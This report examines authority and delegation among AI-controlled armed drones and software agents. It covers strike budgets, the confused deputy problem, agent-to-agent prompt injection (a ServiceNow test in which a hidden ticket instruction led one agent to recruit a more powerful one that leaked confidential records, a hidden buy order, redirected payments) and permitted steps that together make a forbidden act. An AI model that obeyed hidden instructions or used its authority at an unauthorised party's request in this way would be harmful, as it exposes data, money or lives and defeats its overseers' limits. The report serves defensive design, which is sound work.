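Zhu and Wang assume that the AI models may be malicious or confused but that nobody has corrupted the ledgers. An enemy who captured group A's computer could, for instance, restore an old copy of its ledger, which would make two used releases available again. Zhu and Wang suggest tying each ledger to an outside record that only moves forward, such as a hardware counter. This would help reveal the change, but an enemy with physical access might be able to tamper with the counter too.

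As with a stolen key, the enemy would gain no authority over groups B and C, so the damage would depend mainly on how many weapons group A carried. If each of A's four drones carried one weapon and the enemy could make them all fire, the total could reach eight strikes even if B and C kept to their shares.

The protocol also requires every shot to pass through the release mechanism. A maintenance switch or backup radio link that fires the weapon directly would bypass the ledger. One-way attack drones are harder to restrict this way because they destroy a target by flying into it. A mechanism that controls only the explosive charge would not stop such a drone from crashing into a vehicle, so the check would also have to cover the flight controls.

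A one-way drone may also destroy its own record of the attack. If no receipt got out first, its release would permanently count as used. That would be correct if the drone hit something and would waste a strike if the enemy shot it down first, but either way no other group could fire an extra weapon.

Finally, the captain and the manufacturer must agree on what counts as one release. If one drone drops a single bomb and another fires a pod of rockets with one command, "six releases" could mean different amounts of force. Zhu and Wang require a fixed maximum for each action and a mechanism to enforce it. For the rocket pod, the captain could count every rocket separately or forbid the drone from firing more than one at a time.

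## The confused deputy: when a unit uses its authority at another's request

A drone group can attack a target at the request of a machine that has no authority to attack, while staying within its own area, deadline and share of the strike budget. The request does not expand the group's credential, so neither the narrowing check nor the ledger of releases would detect a fault. The group may then be a confused deputy. Computer scientists have had a remedy for decades, but it works much better for files than for requests for fire.

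### The compiler and the billing file

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which software architect Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. They could also name a file to receive its debugging output, which helps programmers find mistakes.

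The compiler also kept statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It stored them in a protected directory called SYSX, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

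Every permission check passed. The customer had permission to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The operating system never checked whether the customer had permission to write there, because the write request came from the compiler.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject any output file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to write elsewhere. It could reject everything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to it. It could reject the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

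The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler its licence. Something similar could happen to a drone group. Software that follows up every message from a scout is fairly harmless while the group carries only cameras, but it becomes dangerous once someone fits weapons, even though the code is unchanged.

### Ambient authority and Hardy's remedy

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It needed its own licence to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using.

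In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person walking up to it is worthy. The compiler supplied only a file name, and the licence applied automatically.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then ask to open the billing file on the customer's authority, and the request would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection.

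Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a thing and gives its holder the right to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it. The compiler would hold a separate capability for its statistics file.

Separate keys make confusion avoidable but do not rule it out. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out that a program can still go wrong if it tries every key it holds until one works. It has to keep track of what each key is for.

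This part of the remedy applies to armed drones. Suppose a drone has one credential for attacking launchers and another for defending its group. If its software tries both whenever a target appears, the drone might use the self-defence credential to destroy a launcher outside its area. The software should instead have to choose a credential before each attack, and the gateway should refuse the attack if that credential does not cover it.

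### How one software agent recruits another

Surapani and colleagues explain why language models make confused deputies more likely. A compiler follows fixed code, whereas a model's decision depends on the wording of its input and can vary from one run to the next. The harmful request may also be inside an email or document that the agent was only asked to read.

Requests between agents carry a similar risk, because an agent without permission can ask one that has it to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this failure depends on the receiving agent treating the request as sanctioned. Developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

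Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed how this can happen in a test of ServiceNow's software, which companies use to run their help desks. He created an account that could submit tickets but could not read anyone else's, and used it to submit a ticket with instructions for AI agents hidden in its description. When an administrator set an agent to work on the ticket, that agent enlisted a more powerful one, which could read and change records. Although ServiceNow's protection against hidden instructions was on throughout, the more powerful agent copied confidential text from another ticket into Costello's, where his account could read it.

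By default, ServiceNow's agents could find each other and belonged to the same team. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that ServiceNow considered this the intended behaviour and had updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. Customers could change the settings, but Costello found that many did not realise the agents were grouped together. AppOmni (2025) announced a product for blocking such attacks the same month, so it had a commercial interest in the finding. The published accounts describe a researcher's test, not a theft from a real customer.

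The case also exposes a weakness in one formal definition. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) compares the permissions of the agent with those of the user who started the task. If R is the set of permitted pairs, the agent becomes a confused deputy when it opens a resource for which:

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

On this view, the agent should act with the user's permissions instead of its own. That would not have stopped Costello, because the agents already ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task. The harmful instruction came from whoever wrote the ticket, and this view doesn't account for that person. The definition in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) covers the case better: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

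*Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) summarizes a demonstration that is closer to the military problem. A financial assistant with authority to trade asked a research agent for market news. The research agent returned a summary containing a hidden instruction to buy shares, and the assistant followed it and bought ten.

### The scout and the armed group

Suppose the captain's mission includes a scout drone that may observe and report but not attack. At 13:15 the scout reports to the eastern group that a missile launcher is 9.5 km east and 6 km north, inside the group's strip. The group has a credential for launchers in that strip until 15:00 and two unused releases. The group sends an armed drone, which fires.

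The shot passes every check at the armed drone's gateway, but the position and the words "missile launcher" came from the scout. The group acted on them because they arrived over the mission network, which admits only units with valid keys. A valid key shows that the scout belongs to the mission, but not that it may choose targets.

Whether the group was a confused deputy depends on how it used the message. If it checked the vehicle with its own cameras and judged that an attack would serve the mission, it used its own authority properly. If any message from a friendly unit was enough to make it fire, the scout chose the target and so had, in practice, the engagement authority that its grant withheld. The Afghan soldiers at Kunduz gained a similar influence over the American gunship through their requests.

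Software developers often leave the same gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between giving an agent a tool and permitting a particular use of it. The paper examines the public code of three agent-building toolkits, from LangChain, LlamaIndex and the payments company Stripe. All three limited which tools an agent could use, but by default none reliably checked the values the model filled in, such as the account that would receive a payment.

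Mellafe Zuvic's test used a fixed output in place of a deceived model. The output was a request to redirect a merchant's payments to an attacker's account. LangChain's default software carried out the request. His program, ScopeGate, blocked it because the account was not on a list that people had approved beforehand. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 attempts in a fixed set of attacks, after he corrected a flaw that the tests had revealed in an earlier version. The payments were simulated, and he was testing his own design.

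He also summarizes a comparison of 27 models, in which cheaper models attempted the attacker's action in about 60 per cent of trials on average, compared with 19 per cent for the leading models. This matters for drones because their onboard computers may only be able to run small models.

A list like ScopeGate's is hard to make for weapon targets. A company knows which accounts its merchants use, but the captain cannot list launchers that nobody has found yet, so someone has to add them during the mission. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no entry on the list may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because whatever corrupted the request could also corrupt the list. A scout that recognises launchers with an AI model would break that rule every time it added one to the list.

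### Why observers must be able to ask

Hardy's remedy, applied literally, would require the scout to hand over the right to attack the launcher along with the launcher's position. The scout has no such right, so it could never name a target. The rule that an agent should act with the requester's permissions has the same effect, because a group acting with the scout's permissions could not fire.

Armed forces rely on observers who can request fire but cannot order it. In a field manual used by the U.S. Marine Corps, the artillery observer finds a target and sends a request to a separate fire direction centre, which works out the firing data and turns the request into commands for the guns. Air support also separates finding a target from deciding what to do about it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), the supported ground commander sets the priority of targets and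 the effects and timing of the attack.

Giving the scout authority to strike would satisfy both rules but defeat their purpose, because every observer would then hold engagement authority, and an enemy who captured an unarmed scout would gain the right to direct weapons. This dilemma did not arise with Hardy's compiler, because a customer who wants output in a file normally has access to that file, whereas an observer's job is to request strikes it may not carry out itself.

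### Separating report, request and approval

The remedy fits better later, between the unit that approves a strike and the drone that carries it out. The mission network could carry three kinds of message, each with a different effect.

| Message | Who may send it | What it contains | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Any unit with sensors | What the unit detected, where, when and with which sensor | Nothing |
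| Request | A unit with permission to ask for fire | The report and the desired effect | The approver may consider a strike |
| Approval | The captain, or a unit with engagement authority | One target, one armed unit, one release and an expiry time | That unit may attack that target |

The approval is close to a capability in Hardy's sense, because it identifies the target and carries the right to attack it. The scout can send reports and requests, but the armed drone's gateway accepts only approvals. This arrangement combines artillery practice with an idea from computer security. It has not been tested on armed drones, so it is still only an analogy.

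If the messages are separate, an order hidden in a report, like the instruction to buy shares, could not release a weapon by itself. A captured scout could lie about a target but could not authorize an attack on it. The armed group also could not use its approval for one launcher against a different vehicle down the road.

AppOmni recommends a similar approval step for office agents. It says tools that change records or send email should run in a supervised mode, in which a user reviews each action. It also advises putting harmless agents on separate teams from powerful ones, so that a deceived agent can't recruit a powerful one.

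A person could manage the approvals, since six weapon releases need only about six, plus a decision on each request that the captain refuses. But an enemy with a captured scout could send dozens of false requests to wear the captain down. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who are asked for approval too often get tired and start giving broad standing permissions. Limiting how many requests each scout may send would help, but jamming could still stop an approval from arriving before the launcher drives away.

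The captain could instead let the AI commander approve strikes, but it might then become the confused deputy, because it would hold engagement authority and read messages from scouts, as the eastern group did. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the danger that a powerful agent accepts a forged message from a weaker one without verifying its authority. Changing the message format helps little if the AI commander approves every request. Its approval has to depend on something the scout does not control, such as another sensor or a condition in the captain's root grant. Even then, an AI commander that approves requests one at a time would not catch permitted attacks that together do something the captain forbade.

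### When the report is false

Suppose the scout's software misidentifies a lorry carrying steel pipes as a launcher. The scout reports the detection and requests a strike, the captain approves, and the armed drone destroys the lorry, with every unit acting within its authority.

An enemy could cause the same result deliberately. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) describes an attack on a robot testbed in which false data sent over a communication link could add, remove or replace objects in the robots' shared map. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that even a few compromised robots can harm a team's performance by reporting false detections or leaving out real ones.

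A sceptic could reply that the lorry was destroyed because the evidence was wrong, not because the authorization was. At Tymshare the facts were never in doubt. The file was the billing file, and the customer had no right to overwrite it. With the lorry, the permissions were in order but the facts were wrong. An armed drone that made the same mistake with its own camera would also have fired, without any request from a scout. On this argument, the designers should improve the sensors instead of adding more credentials.

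Robotics researchers are doing roughly that. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026), drones check the map data they receive from others against their own observations. The method is meant to counter an attacker who poses as several drones at once. It requires the drones' views to overlap, but a commander usually sends a scout where the armed drones are not looking. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* found that hand-written rules for such comparisons can fail when there are many attackers or little overlap.

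Robots can also learn which links to trust by combining readings from anomaly-detection software over time, as in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*. There may not be enough time for this if the launcher leaves after a few minutes, particularly if the scout has only just joined the mission.

The authorization should state how much evidence a strike needs and who must supply it, even though the sceptic is right that no signature could have shown what the lorry was carrying. If the captain's grant requires confirmation from two sensors, a strike based on one report is unauthorized even if the launcher is real. A grant that lets a single report trigger a strike gives the scout a large share of the decision. A practical test is whether the scout could cause an attack by lying, without any other unit being able to notice.

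Surapani and colleagues make a similar point about software. They keep two separate records, one of who holds authority and who passed it on, and one of where each piece of information came from. Both should be checked before an action, because an agent with the authority to act may be prompted by information that should not be allowed to trigger the action. For the captain's mission, the approval would have to list the reports it was based on, and the gateway could refuse one based on too few.

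The number of reports matters less than their independence. Suppose a scout mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary lorries for launchers. If it passes 400 lorries, it will wrongly report about 20. A second scout with the same error rate and independent errors would make the same mistake on only about one of those 20. But if both scouts run the same image-recognition software, they may mistake the same lorries for launchers. If the second scout repeats what the first sent, its report adds nothing. The errors of a camera and a radar would probably be more independent than those of two cameras.

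Requiring both sensors to confirm a target also means missing more real ones. If each sensor recognises 90 per cent of launchers and their errors are independent, both will recognise only 81 per cent. The captain might accept that loss near a village but not in an empty desert, so the requirement should be a field in the root grant that the AI commander can tighten but not relax. Units following every rule would still strike a well-made decoy, or a lorry that resembles a launcher on both camera and radar.

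## Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden act

An AI commander that approves attacks one at a time can allow a series of attacks that together do what the captain forbade. Oktenli's commentary for the Modern War Institute describes a machine that makes hundreds of small decisions a minute ("move here, scan that, open this"), each acceptable alone but harmful in sequence. He does not explain how a check could recognise a dangerous sequence. Muruaga offers a detailed method, but he designed it for office agents, so applying it to armed drones is an untested analogy.

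### The file and the email

Muruaga's central example is an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send email outside the company. It could need both permissions for ordinary tasks, such as summarising a contract and arranging a meeting with a supplier. But an attacker who hides an instruction in a web page could get the agent to read the contract and then email it to a stranger.

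The gateway checks each action separately. It confirms that the agent may read confidential documents when the agent opens the contract, and that the agent may send email when it sends the email. The email is harmful because the agent opened the contract two minutes earlier, but the request to send it doesn't show that. A stricter check on the email would not solve this if it still examined only that request.

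People who review such requests have the same difficulty. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers approved or denied actions that an agent proposed. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only, but a hidden instruction leads the agent to build the report from raw invoice rows. The agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Across all scenarios, volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests, compared with 32.5 per cent for those who saw a full log of earlier steps and 24.2 per cent for those who saw a statement of the combined effect. The study was too small to show that the statement worked better than the log, but both worked much better than the ordinary prompt. A captain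 who approves strikes by hand would probably also need the history behind each target, and might still approve some strikes that should be denied.

### Composition closure

Muruaga's remedy is composition closure, a list of combinations of actions that agents may not complete within a session. In the office example, the list contains the pair "read confidential document" and "send external email". The gateway records every type of action the agents have carried out. Once any agent has read a confidential document, the gateway refuses all external email for the rest of the session. The record is kept outside the model, so injected text cannot erase it. Under the scope-intersection rule described earlier, prohibitions accumulate down the delegation chain, so an agent cannot remove an entry from the list by delegating the task.

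Muruaga defines the pairs without an order, so the gateway blocks whichever action comes second. An agent that emails a supplier in the morning could not open a confidential contract that afternoon in the same session, even though nothing would leak.

Pairs also miss longer attacks. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent reads a confidential document, writes the contents to another file and sends that file through an internal channel that the rules leave open. Forbidding any two of these steps would stop a lot of normal work, so the rule has to name all three. Muruaga therefore adds ordered sequences of any length. Let h be the history so far and K the list of forbidden sequences. The gateway refuses action a if:

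h followed by a contains some sequence in K, in order

Other actions may come in between, so an attacker cannot evade the rule by padding the sequence with harmless steps.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) explains that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither could reach alone. This can happen when the capability requires two others at once and each agent holds one of them. A map of the system that only links capabilities in pairs cannot represent that requirement.

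Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list includes at least one pair that each such outcome requires. When an agent attempts the second action of the pair, the first is already in the record, so the gateway refuses. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The list is complete. A user's declared task can remove a pair from it before the session starts, and the guarantee then covers only the pairs that remain.
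2. The gateway decides on one action at a time. Otherwise, two agents acting at the same moment could both pass before either action reached the record.
3. The list does not change during the session.

### What the blast-radius theorem bounds

Muruaga's other main theorem concerns the damage a compromised agent could do. Engineers call this its blast radius, a term that here has nothing to do with explosives. Each resource r has a damage score between 0 and 1. Each agent i has a set of permitted resources Rᵢ, a ceiling βᵢ and a running total uᵢ of the budget already used. Its blast radius is the set of permitted resources whose scores fit within the remaining budget:

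BRᵢ = Rᵢ ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βᵢ − uᵢ}

The theorem states that an agent's blast radius never exceeds that of the agent above it:

BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁

The proof requires that scopes narrow at each link, ceilings never rise, every agent inherits the total its parent has used, and all agents use the same damage scores. Under these conditions, both parts of the intersection can only stay the same or shrink at each link, so by induction, the result holds down the whole chain.

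For example, suppose an orchestrator has a ceiling of 0.8 and has used 0.3, which leaves 0.5. Under Muruaga's default, the ceiling falls by 30 per cent at each link, so a helper agent has a ceiling of 0.56. It inherits the 0.3 already used, which leaves 0.26. The orchestrator could alter a shared team document, which scores 0.40 in Muruaga's illustration, but the helper could not. If the helper's total started at zero, it would have 0.56 left, more than the orchestrator's 0.5, and the theorem would fail.

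The theorem covers a single chain, which Muruaga defines as an ordered sequence in which each agent receives authority from the one before. The proof compares each agent only with its parent. If the orchestrator appoints three such helpers, each has 0.26 left, so together they can use 0.78 although the orchestrator had only 0.5. No helper can reach a resource that the orchestrator couldn't, because each helper's set lies within the orchestrator's. But the total damage can exceed the limit, because the proof doesn't add up the branches.

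Muruaga writes that the theorem still holds if an attacker compromises several agents. That is true of each agent's own limit, but two compromised helpers could together exceed their parent's limit. The captain's three groups would therefore still need exclusive shares of the strike budget, as in Zhu and Wang's scheme.

### Results with a compromised model

Muruaga reports 3,154 test instances from six sets of tests, two of which overlap because they use the same office tasks. The most informative set covers the case where an attacker already controls the model. In 609 pairings of a task with an attack, the test software waited for the agent's first legitimate step and then inserted the attacker's action itself, so the results depend mainly on the gateway and little on whether the model would have resisted the attack.

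| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration (sending data or money out) | 75–100% in four domains | 0% | Forbidden combinations |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% | Comparison with the declared task |
| Manipulation of records | 90.5% | 12.1% | Comparison with the declared task |

So composition closure explains most of the first row but not the other two, where the gateway compared each action with a task description that the user had fixed before the session.

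Across 949 pairings, the agents' completion rate also fell, by 8.6 percentage points when the tests simulated a person approving high-impact actions and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those actions outright. In the banking tests, strict enforcement lowered the rate from 68.8 to 50.0 per cent. In the captain's mission, the equivalent would be refusing some legitimate strikes.

Eighteen of the 609 attacks still succeeded. In fourteen, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, such as adding a calendar event, so the gateway could not tell them apart. The same problem would arise if a unit attacked the wrong launcher. The other four succeeded because the list lacked the pair "read" and "delete". Muruaga does not regard either problem as a core limitation. But his proof assumes that the list is complete, and the policy he prepared for this test left out a pair it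 needed. In separate tests, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0 to 39.9 per cent.

A list of combinations also cannot stop a harmful act that takes only one step. In the same tests, 60.4 per cent of the attacks that caused direct harm still succeeded.

*Bounded Agents* is a preprint by one independent researcher, Muruaga, who also wrote the policies and designed the attacks meant to defeat them. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and the proofs are not machine-checked. Progent, a rival system that Muruaga tested with hand-written policies, also stopped all the attacks in the comparison, with a similar loss of useful work. This suggests that careful policies may matter as much as his mechanism.

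Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that keeping a history helps. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, they tested an agent that shared calendar details. In 22 of 60 runs, each disclosure was permitted, but together they exceeded what the user had agreed to. Checking each action against the user's purpose only reduced this to 20 runs, while checking the running total of disclosures reduced it to zero without blocking any legitimate run.

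### The relabelled track

A track is mission software's record of one detected object, including its position and a label such as "bus" or "missile launcher". First sightings are often wrong, so some unit has to be able to correct labels. Suppose the AI commander lets group A correct labels in the marked area and group B attack any track labelled "missile launcher" in the eastern strip. Each group may do only what the captain allowed.

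If group A relabels a bus as a missile launcher, group B is allowed to attack the bus. Together the two groups can attack anything that has a track in the strip, and the captain's limit on target types no longer restricts them. Group A never has to request a strike, so an approver who checks only requests would find nothing unusual. Separating the authority to identify targets from the authority to engage them, as U.S. Air Force doctrine does for air defence, is not enough by itself, because the unit that assigns labels still determines what the other may attack.

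A rule that simply forbade the pair "change a label" and "attack" would be far too broad. The first correction anywhere in the area would end all attacks for the rest of the mission. The rule has to refer to a particular track. Let v be the unit that gave track x its current label:

Refuse attack(u, x) unless confirm(w, x) has occurred since label(v, x), with w ≠ v.

No unit may attack a track until a unit other than the one that labelled it has confirmed the label. The confirming unit may be the attacker, provided it uses its own sensor. Labelling must include opening a new track as well as changing an old one. Otherwise, group A could avoid the check by deleting the bus's track and opening another in the same place.

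This rule needs more than Muruaga's list provides. His entries name types of action, such as "read" or "send", but not the particular object. His forbidden sequences also stay forbidden for the whole session, whereas here a confirmation makes the attack permissible. The rule would stop one captured group, but not two working together.

### When the two groups cannot share a history

At 13:10 group A changes the label on track 31 from "bus" to "missile launcher". The network passes the new label to group B, but not a record of who changed it. At 13:12 jamming cuts group B off, and at 13:15 one of its drones prepares to attack. In this example, each gateway refuses an attack only if its own history contains an unconfirmed labelling.

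| Record checked | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's history | 13:10, labels track 31 | No attack to refuse |
| Group B's history | 13:15, requests attack on track 31 | Attack goes ahead |
| Both histories combined | Label at 13:10, attack request at 13:15, no confirmation | Attack refused |

Muruaga's system has a similar gap between sessions. Of 24 attack variants aimed at a forbidden outcome, only one succeeded, and it did the reading in one session and the sending in another. Groups that cannot exchange histories have much the same gap between them.

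Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, compared checking pieces of information separately with checking them together. They gave several software agents fragments of a protected record, none of which revealed the whole. Another agent could assemble the record and propose a forbidden use of it. When the software checked each fragment separately, 413 of 480 forbidden actions went ahead. When it checked the fragments together, none did. Either way, 459 of 480 required authorized actions were completed. The researchers constructed these cases to isolate the failure, so the figures do not show how often it happens in practice.

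When Zhang and colleagues split a record among the largest number of agents they tested, their software could not connect the pieces in 19 of 168 cases, although no information was missing. Their system let such unresolved actions proceed. Hossain and colleagues' monitor instead returns "unknown" when the history is incomplete, and their gate then blocks the action. Blocking seems the better default for track 31, although it would also make group B leave real launchers alone if it could not establish who had labelled them.

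Another option is to send the history with the track. *HCAP* (2018) describes credentials for small networked devices that carry a record of past access, so separate guards can apply history-based rules without a central guard. Track 31 could carry signed entries showing who labelled it and who confirmed the label. Group B's gateway could then apply the rule during jamming by refusing any track without a confirmation.

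The entries can show that a confirmation took place, but not that the label has stayed the same since. If group A realises at 13:14 that the vehicle labelled a launcher is a bus, group B will not receive the correction. Confirmations therefore need to expire, perhaps after two minutes for a vehicle that can move.

### Can anyone list every dangerous combination?

Nobody can list every dangerous combination in advance, and an enemy needs to find only one that was left out. Even eight types of action can form 28 pairs and, if actions may repeat, 512 ordered sequences of three and 4,096 of four.

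Some combinations do not fit on such a list. When two groups destroy launchers on different roads and together block the last way out of a village, both actions have the type "attack launcher". The captain's order allows up to six such attacks, so a rule against a second one would also forbid most of the mission.

Pandey and colleagues strengthen the objection by showing that some violations do not appear in any single history. They describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when a person is busy but not why. It offers one meeting time if the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and another if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine alone, but the difference between them reveals which kind of meeting it is. They prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind.

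A military equivalent might be an order not to let the ethnicity of nearby villages influence which launcher the drones attack first. Attacking the eastern launcher first breaks no rule by itself. Only a second run with the villages swapped could show whether ethnicity affected the choice.

The best approach is to start by listing the outcomes to prevent, rather than combinations of steps. Muruaga's procedure then finds the shortest sequence that produces each outcome and confirms that the list of forbidden combinations blocks it. For an office system with 32 tools, that list needed only seven pairs and eight longer sequences.

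For the village, the captain could skip the sequences and have software test, before each release, whether at least one road would still be open afterwards. That would cover methods nobody had thought of, including a strike on a bridge, as long as the map was correct and the groups shared a record of earlier strikes. The captain would still have to name the outcome, and Muruaga's measure of coverage also counts only the outcomes on the list.

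Software can help find sequences that people miss. Pandey and colleagues built a program that searches a model of a system for the shortest series of permitted actions that breaks a stated policy. Its results matched those of an exhaustive search on small models. On one model with 11 actions, it found sequences of up to 12 steps in less than a tenth of a second. It would probably find the sequence in the relabelled bus example quickly, but only if an engineer had included changeable labels in the model. A model of a real mission would also be much larger than any they tested.

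Designers can also attach limits to information instead of listing the ways agents might combine it. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which every piece of data carries a list of places it may go. If an agent combines salary figures with public news, the summary may go only where both sources may go, so nobody has to foresee that combination. A track with an unconfirmed label could similarly carry a restriction against attack, which would also apply to any target list that an AI model built from it. The protection still depends heavily on how well the policy is written. In one test, the system blocked every attack when experts wrote the tool descriptions, but only 27.3 per cent of attacks when the descriptions were naive.

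None of these methods would detect the influence of ethnicity. To address it, Pandey and colleagues suggest accepting false alarms, comparing runs, or keeping the forbidden information away from the agent. In their tests, eight of nine language models never blocked the scheduling leak when they judged one step at a time, but eight of the nine flagged it every time when they saw both runs. The captain's staff could compare simulated missions before launch, or remove ethnicity from the data the AI commander receives, although village names might still reveal it.

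The staff could also forbid, by default, every pair of actions that nobody had approved. With eight types of action, there are 28 pairs, which they could review in an afternoon. An oversight would then lead to a refused strike instead of an unauthorized one. This rule would probably also block more legitimate strikes than a list like Muruaga's.

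## Whether a machine may delegate at all: military directives and the Autonomy Under Law proposal

Signed credentials, strike budgets and lists of forbidden outcomes all depend on the captain being legally allowed to let the AI commander delegate authority to other machines. Current rules address this only indirectly. Their main provisions cover the people who use force and the weapons that attack, and the position of a machine between the two is unclear.

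### The US directive and its overdue revision

The current version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US rule, dates from January 2023. According to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A captain who sets an area and a deadline and allows six weapon releases has exercised some judgment, but it is debatable whether the level is still appropriate after an AI commander and a drone group have each divided the mission. The clause does not specify a level or distinguish between weapons that receive their limits from a person and those that receive them from another machine.

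The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes a memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, which tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions. The memorandum also orders an update of the directive and, as the Associated Press quotes it, calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That description could fit either an AI commander that passed on only the authority the captain allowed or a system that may not pass on any.

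The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, to finish the update. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal paper from November (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), found no public evidence that the Pentagon had done so.

US targeting doctrine has meanwhile moved towards more autonomy. In April the Pentagon approved a revision without announcing it. Bloomberg News reporters reviewed the changes, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas now a human initiates them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both can be true, since the official was describing current systems. If AI did initiate strikes, the captain would only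 monitor them and try to notice a bad one in time to stop it.

Companies can try to add limits by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted an assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed any use it considered lawful. He sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Even with such an assurance, the parties could disagree about whether an orchestrator that only writes orders for armed drones is part of an autonomous weapon.

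### Australia's accountable officers

Australia's Department of Defence has published policy settings for its own use of AI. According to Blycha and colleagues' summary of the 2025 text, every function that uses AI must have an identifiable Accountable Officer, who answers for its actions, outcomes and decisions. Nobody can transfer that accountability to a technology. Accountable Officers may delegate authority through the chain of command, but they must document each delegation and each transfer of accountability to another officer. People must also be able to trace a system's outputs to its inputs. The Accountable Officer chooses how closely humans control the system.

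These rules suit a captain who delegates to a lieutenant, but an AI commander cannot be an Accountable Officer, so it is unclear whether its grants to the drone groups count as delegations. If they do, the force has to document all 5,400 of them, which software could manage. If they do not, they are part of how the system works, and the Accountable Officer permits them by choosing a form of control that includes them. In that case, the force may not have to document each one. An officer remains accountable for the strike either way.

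### The UN talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In principles from 2019, its members affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.

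That phrase matters most for an AI commander, and its wording supports two readings. On the strict reading, every link in the chain of command has to be human, so a drone may not take its authority from a machine. On the looser reading, the chain is human as long as it starts with an officer who stays responsible for everything below.

The definition of an autonomous weapon leaves a similar gap. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), these weapons select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. In a delegation chain, one machine may select the target and another engage it, as when the unarmed AI commander picks out a launcher and assigns it to an armed drone. A treaty that applied the definition to each machine separately might cover neither, while one that treated the chain as a single system would cover both. Blycha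 and colleagues take the wider approach in their proposal, where an "AI agent" can be several agents acting together.

Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. The conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

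Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support adopting binding rules fairly soon, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly had approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument.

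A new international rule on delegation between machines is therefore unlikely before 2028, and it might not be legally binding. Existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, and states must review the legality of each new weapon before using it. Reviewers could examine the AI commander and each type of drone, but would find it harder to examine the chains of delegation these machines form during a mission, because the AI commander may combine units in ways nobody tried beforehand.

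### The rule that a delegate may not delegate

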